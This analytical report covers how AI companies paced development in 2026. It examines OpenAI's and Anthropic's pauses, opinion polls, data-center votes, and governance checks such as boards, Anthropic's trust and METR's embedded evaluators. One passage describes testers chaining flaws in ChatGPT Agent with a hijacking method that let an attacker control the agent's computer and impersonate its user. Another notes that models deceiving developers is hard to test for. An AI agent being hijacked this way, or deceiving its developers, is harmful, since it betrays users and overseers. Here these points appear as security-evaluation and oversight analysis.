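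Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November, when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. Google doesn't seem to have announced a comparable slowdown, even though its employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The delay will probably hurt Anthropic only later in 2027, when the model it had planned to start in November reaches customers late.

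Rodriguez argues that companies will lose more ground by pausing later than by pausing now. At present, a company that stops for a month gives its rivals about a month's lead. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, the rival might make as much progress in that month as it now makes in several.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts that good practices will spread because they help a company compete. He lists hiring, customers and the media as sources of pressure. He also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

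Safety frameworks are his best example. Anthropic published the first, and Obsolete reported that other leading companies followed with their own, even though the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI. But exceptions to these commitments spread too. In April 2025, OpenAI added one that could apply if a rival was careless. Ten months later, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, citing much the same problem. Both companies were responding to similar pressure, and there is no sign that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

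A more recent example might be OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including honesty and care. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that the new version resembles the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, so it might have made the change without Anthropic's example. OpenAI admitted that its models do not yet fully follow the new version.

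Customers sometimes reward a company for a principled decision. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its AI, and its Claude app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily. But the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, didn't refuse as well. It signed its own military contract, and some users left ChatGPT for Claude in protest, as Desmarais reported.

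That refusal was also easy for the public to see and understand. But customers can't tell whether a company tested a model for six days or six weeks, and they may well prefer the company that releases the better model sooner. Recruits learn more about what happens inside a company, so competition for them could encourage careful testing even if competition for customers doesn't. A race to the top will probably work best for practices that outsiders can see and that don't make the product worse or later, and slowing down usually meets neither condition. Amodei seems to accept some of this, since he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

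### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents are the most likely cause of the pauses in August and September. OpenAI had competed for years without pausing for safety, then paused twice within about ten weeks of the break-in. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic's summer pause also followed its own incidents.

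OpenAI gave a slightly different account, telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. That commitment may have influenced the decision to pause, even though it was voluntary and critics had dismissed it as weak. It is hard to know how much, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and might have paused after such an embarrassing incident anyway.

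Stock listings could have encouraged the companies either to speed up or to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in August, when investors wanted growth but another break-in could have spoiled the sale. Within nine days in June, Anthropic filed for its listing, called for a coordinated slowdown and released Fable 5. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI. The rise shows very little about how investors judged the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that same day as MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

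No federal law required any of these pauses, but companies may have been trying to influence the laws they expected. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. A company that has already slowed down can ask Congress to bind its competitors and look less self-serving. It may also hope to persuade Congress that strict rules are unnecessary. Both motives would lead to the same pause, so no one can tell from its timing which one mattered.

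The evidence on competition is more direct for the loosened rules, because OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned rivals when they explained the changes. OpenAI wrote its exception for what a competitor might release, and Anthropic tied its promise to the size of its lead, so competition now affects what each company has committed to do. This is true even if the companies blamed their rivals because that sounds better than wanting more revenue.

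Competition might also limit how long companies are willing to pause. OpenAI's pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, with its largest run on hold somewhat longer, and Anthropic's training delay is six weeks so far. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months at a time when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. A company with a lead of a few months could take any of these delays without losing it, but engineers may also have needed that long to fix the problems. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which a company found a problem that took longer to fix than its lead could last. No public case so far clearly fits that description, but Anthropic could provide one in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security and alignment, and by then OpenAI and Google may well have released something better than Claude.

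## Surveys of experts, employees and the public

A rule that slowed every AI company would need political support, and people who want one often say that the support already exists. Rodriguez, for example, said that two thirds of Americans "across the political spectrum" think AI is moving too fast, and that the people building it agree. Polls support most of her claim about the public. The evidence about people who build AI is weaker, because much of it consists of signatures on a letter.

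### Where "two thirds of Americans" comes from

Her figure probably comes from the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% chose "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

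Two other poll results from that autumn are easy to confuse with this one. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the country. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

"Across the political spectrum" slightly overstates the agreement in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said "too fast". If Republicans made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error for them alone would be around 5 points, so it isn't certain that most Republicans agree.

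People can also mean different things by "too fast". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A limit on training frontier models might do little for him, because companies could keep putting existing AI into trucks. Someone who feared human extinction might give the pollster the same answer but want a very different policy.

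### How the question changes the answer

A week before the AP-NORC poll, YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. CBS News attributes their reluctance to stop development partly to this view and partly to hopes for medical discoveries.

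AP-NORC instead asked how important each of several aims, including competing with China, should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Beating China therefore looks like a fairly low priority in this poll but a majority demand in the other, though the two polls took place within two weeks of each other.

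There was a similar contrast in the ABC News poll, where 57% of people said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of wording, because the questions differed in subject as well as wording. A pollster could isolate it by asking a random half of the sample whether the United States should slow AI development, and the other half whether it should do so even if China did not.

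All these polls are American. In Britain, a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey found that 28% of people thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 57% thought the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The British respondents were less worried than the American ones, but the survey is three years old, and someone who expects AI to do more good than harm can still want it to arrive more slowly.

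### Votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and support most other internet services. Voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of the measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. It also gives Ballotpedia's total for the year, 46 of 47. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed development. It also cites an activist group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

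A vote is stronger evidence than a poll answer in that people took the trouble to cast it and it had consequences, but these votes were about data centers rather than the pace of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. A voter might oppose a data center because of her power bill even if she thought AI was moving too slowly, or support one because the town needed the tax revenue even if AI frightened her.

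Many of the measures were also narrow. Some applied only to facilities that would draw more than 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. A stricter measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). To add up such different questions, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorted each result into "Restrict" or "Allow", which counts a temporary limit the same as a ban.

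The places that voted weren't typical either. Citizens, not officials, proposed more than half of the measures, and they were most likely to do so where opposition was already strong. But opposition isn't limited to those places. The New Republic cites a national survey from August in which 75% of people opposed data centers in their own communities. If enough towns refuse data centers, the shortage of computing power could slow AI even if nobody voted to slow it, but for now a company that one town turns away can often build in another.

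### What specialists in AI risk think of the race

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people rate the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. In October and again in November, the researchers showed them how everyone had rated each question and the unsigned explanations, then let them revise their own ratings. Of the original group, 214 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the explanations can resolve disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

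For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who put 5 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 40 on severe and 15 on catastrophic would have given the risk an average severity of 3.5.

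One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe AI. It averaged 3.49, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from racing at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. That is a larger proportional fall than for the two risks it tied with, so the experts may think racing is relatively easy to restrain. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have had a different policy in mind.

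The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. For nearly all of the risks, AI users and the affected public typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, but the affected public usually scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. These experts therefore see much the same externality as the industry's critics do, in which companies make decisions whose dangers fall mostly on other people.

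The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and they rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Those who rated competitive dynamics were therefore likely to take that risk seriously already. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Many of them have presumably also read the mathematical models of racing, so their ratings don't independently confirm those models.

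Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how fast AI should develop or which remedies would work. An expert could consider the race very dangerous and still think that audits or legal liability would do more good than a slowdown.

### What AI researchers think of the pace

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did ask a much broader group about the speed of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

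| Preferred pace of AI progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current pace | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In total, 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* emphasizes that three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower", but "somewhat slower" was the most popular answer. "Current pace" also meant the pace less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and a researcher comfortable with that pace might well not be comfortable with today's.

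AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The higher estimate might have made more researchers favor a slower pace, but someone who puts the risk at 10% may still want AI's benefits soon.

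O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction because it frames the subject around one kind of danger and hides how much researchers disagree. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. These answers can be consistent with those AI Impacts received, since a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. But quoting only one of the surveys will make researchers seem much more frightened, or much calmer, than they are.

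A newer survey, by the website Cybernews, is too small to update the 2023 figures. It questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026, and almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced AI slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, puts the share who would slow or stop it at more than half. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Cybernews also asked about the most advanced AI, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, so the difference in answers may not reflect a change of opinion.

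### Why signatures are not a survey

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI if that becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although some headlines described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

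A survey covers people on every side of a question within a defined group, while a letter includes only those who agree and are willing to say so in public. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed but worried about their careers. Some signers may have felt pressure to sign, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and several of their most senior people signed it.

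Calculating the share of staff who signed requires deciding who could have signed. The 1,171 signatures would be about 23% of a hypothetical 5,000 eligible people, or about 6% of a hypothetical 20,000. Eligibility is hard to decide because Google and Meta employ many people who don't work on frontier AI, and the signers also included staff of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines.

The signatories' names are more informative than their number. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed the statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They experience that pressure directly, so their word is good evidence that it exists. But the claim is also convenient for executives, because it explains why their own companies haven't slowed down more.

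The signers didn't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that the world was in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. An anonymous poll offering employees the same three choices AP-NORC gave the public would show much more about their views, including how many think AI is moving too slowly.

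### Who should act, and who would pay

The public, the experts and the employees who signed the letter agree more clearly on who should act than on how fast AI should develop. CBS News reports that Americans tend to doubt that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and want companies and government to share the job. The Delphi experts also gave most of the responsibility to developers and public authorities, and the employees asked for the government's help. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but researchers were almost evenly divided on speed when AI Impacts asked them.

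People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. But slowing it down could mean waiting longer for new medical treatments or losing some of the US lead over China, and the CBS News poll suggests that many of the people who want a slower pace also care about both. Some would probably change their minds if a pollster described these trade-offs, but others would not. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

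The people who voted against data centers accepted that their towns might lose jobs and tax revenue, but they could expect local benefits in return, such as lower electricity bills or less noise. The main benefit of slower AI development would be a smaller chance of disaster for everyone in the world, and no voter could be sure of having received it.

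## Boards, trusts and outside evaluators as checks on founders

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive. Some AI companies have also set up unusual bodies to restrain the people in charge, and outsiders have begun to inspect the companies' work. In judging any of these checks, it helps to ask whether the people doing the checking can see unreleased models, whether they can say no, who pays them, and what happens if the company ignores them.

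### Altman's dismissal and return

By 2023 OpenAI was a large business, but the board of its original nonprofit still controlled it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that Altman had helped design a structure in which the directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive by a majority vote without asking any investor. Altman presented this as a safeguard. "The board can fire me," he told an interviewer that June. "I think that's important."

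On 17 November four of the six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) fired Altman. He and Brockman held the other two seats. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. One of them was Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some shares at a price valuing the company at more than $80 billion, and buyers were unlikely to pay that for a company whose staff had left. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

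Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal power, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and the computing power Microsoft supplied. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

Better preparation might have helped the directors. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for other directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley also described concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If employees had known of these complaints in November 2023, they might have been slower to threaten to leave. But all three witnesses had fallen out with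 Altman, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

The firm also found that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the episode shows how hard it is to remove a popular founder, but it is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model. Delaying one release would threaten the value of employees' shares much less than removing Altman did.

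### What OpenAI's nonprofit still controls

State officials had more success than the board. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new for-profit company run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the company but no longer control it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to block the plan. After talking to them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and completed a revised restructuring that October.

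The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general, so it would risk a lawsuit by ignoring them.

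The foundation can therefore overrule the company, at least on paper. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The committee's power would be clearer if it had stopped a release that Altman wanted, but no such case seems to be public.

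The terms may not last either. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors can weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The company therefore created a trust with five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares, called Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

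The trustees' power is indirect. They can't dismiss Amodei themselves, though they could elect directors who would, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, says they advise the company but do not set its strategy or run it from day to day. If they thought a new model too dangerous, they could only press the directors to block its release and replace those who refused, and by then customers might already be using the model.

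After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. That was good news for investors, but a trust is a weaker check on a chief executive if it can't remove him suddenly.

According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, and the trust was due to elect three of the five directors by November 2024. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That was 17 months later than first scheduled, but before the September 2027 deadline that Kingston mentions. The trustees may have had the right to fill the seats earlier and chosen not to,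 which would suggest they were not very eager to use their power.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Trustees with a similar background may be good at spotting a badly run company, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

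### Who holds the votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Public investors get one vote per share, but a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes that any four of them can decide. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Amodei therefore doesn't have sole control of Anthropic, the kind of control that Musk's colleagues feared Musk would gain over OpenAI in 2017.

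In its prospectus, Anthropic justified giving seven people a majority of the votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This is very close to the belief that critics attribute to founders. Because Anthropic used it to justify voting control in a legal document, it is better evidence than a phrase in an essay. Anthropic also praises its "low-ego" culture in the same filing.

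Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta because he holds most of the shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns 10% of a company and only his shares have ten votes, then for every 100 shares he has 10 × 10 = 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so he controls about 53% of the votes. In 2019 most of Meta's outside shareholders voted for an independent chair, but the proposal failed. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Meta agreed to pay because of government and legal pressure, which Zuckerberg's votes couldn't block.

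Musk has similar power over xAI, because it is now part of SpaceX, whose stock listing concentrated control in his hands. Unhappy shareholders at either company can complain or sell. If either board tried to remove its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, he could replace the directors.

Anthropic's Class F share also differs from Zuckerberg's shares in giving its holders no claim on profits, so the founders could sell or give away all their other shares and keep control. This fits their pledge to donate 80% of their wealth, and it might make them more willing to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But founders who had given away their shares would also lose little money if they ran the company badly.

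The founders' control could last a long time. According to Libnanews, it begins to lapse only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and a 450-day transition follows. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that these later boards would be elected a third at a time, which slows a hostile takeover.

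The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, according to a Harvard paper that Fortune described. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders vote on such matters through a separate class of shares, and their voting power is almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. Altman and his staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could use a vote to defeat the trustees who are meant to check the founders.

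Anthropic is also putting a co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. It can do this because Nasdaq exempts it from some rules on the grounds that the trust controls the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that most directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly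 object to a removal without revealing the removed information.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator with that level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators too. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

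METR completed two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, separately from this arrangement. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

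For the second, which METR published on 5 November, researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal figures on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power it uses and how its unreleased models perform, and they interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic had left the first unchanged, when METR had seen little of its internal information.

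METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Because of the removals, readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

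Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Publishing them could indeed speed up the race that METR is worried about, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove them, and it made the decision itself. A government official with confidential access to the full report could check it without helping Anthropic's rivals.

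The removals also limit what evaluators can do for pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an embedded evaluator makes a slowdown easier to sustain because rivals find out sooner if a company is secretly racing. An estimate between 1.3 and 3 is too vague for that, because rivals couldn't tell whether a company had sped up slightly or tripled its pace.

METR also can't make Anthropic act on its findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety framework, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic postponed training its next model, but it had disclosed that delay in its prospectus before METR's report came out.

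### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The arrangements look alike, but the evaluators and supervisors have very different powers.

| | METR's team at Anthropic | Resident examiners at a large American bank |
|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | About what internal risk staff see, without the design of the models | Almost all of the bank's records, by law |
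| Can they say no? | No, but they can publish criticism | Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice and can remove executives |
| Who pays them? | Donors, while AI companies provide free use of models | Fees on banks, or the central bank's own income |
| What happens if the company ignores them? | Bad publicity | Fines, court orders or, at worst, closure |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away at any time. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, also thinks six people are too few. He told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks get whole teams of examiners.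 He would still rather have the six than not. John Strand, who owns a security company, told the magazine that the arrangement was the best news he had seen all week.

Legal power isn't sufficient either. Federal Reserve examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. This is a reason to give examiners clear deadlines as well as legal powers, and it offers little support for relying on evaluators who have neither.

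### Do outsiders know enough?

One objection to outside checks is that hardly anyone outside the companies understands frontier models well enough to judge them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, came close to agreeing in 2024, when she and other researchers warned in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that lawmakers and executives might be relying on safety tests that did not yet exist.

Outside evaluators have found security flaws that companies missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at CAISI, a US government center, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker remotely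 control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites.

That was a security test of one product, with a clear measure of success. Judging whether a model would deceive its developers is much harder, and the developers don't have a reliable test for it either. Outsiders are therefore at less of a disadvantage than the objection suggests, but the lack of a reliable test also limits how much a favorable review should reassure anyone.

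### Ties to the companies

People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Barnes came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and METR also employs former Anthropic staff, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

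METR says it accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes blogger Kevin Bass's claim that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR. If so, some of METR's backers would gain when Anthropic does well. Protos did not check the claim, and Moskovitz says the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

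The best evidence of METR's independence is that it criticized Anthropic's risk report two weeks before the stock listing. That evidence isn't conclusive, because METR's headline finding of faster progress was unlikely to put off investors. Still, an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the sentence about the public report.

Who chooses the evaluators may matter more than their personal ties to AI companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be competent and independent of the company, for example by not owning its shares. But Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A bank can't choose its examiners, even when it pays for them through fees. An outside body could assign evaluators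 to AI companies in the same way, without having to exclude everyone who once worked for one.

Weak evaluation could also make people feel safer than they are. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). They were criticizing Amodei's proposal for legislation, but the worry applies at least as much to a voluntary arrangement. METR could reduce this danger by stating prominently what it was not allowed to see, as it has promised to do.

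### The White House Accord and audits required by law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could ignore them and lose only some goodwill. It could also limit what the auditor sees. If the company pays the auditor, as is usual in financial audits, the auditor has a reason not to offend it.

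Board committees will probably be stronger at some companies than at others. Anthropic's safety and risk committee currently consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. They would have some protection if they disagreed with Amodei, because he can't remove directors by himself. Members of a similar committee at Meta or SpaceX would owe their seats to the founder they were supposed to restrain. The accord could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to spend much more on safety, as they do in one version of Gan's model.

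Illinois has gone further by passing a law that requires annual audits from 2028. Refusing an audit would then break the law, not just a promise. But an audit is normally a report on what a company has already done, and a critical report doesn't by itself stop a release. A company could also release and replace several models between audits. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026. Annual audits could still be useful for checking lasting practices, such as how a company protects its models from theft or whether it follows its own safety framework. To catch a dangerous model before release, someone would have to be inside the company during training, with the authority to stop it.

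## Historical cases of technologies slowed or stopped

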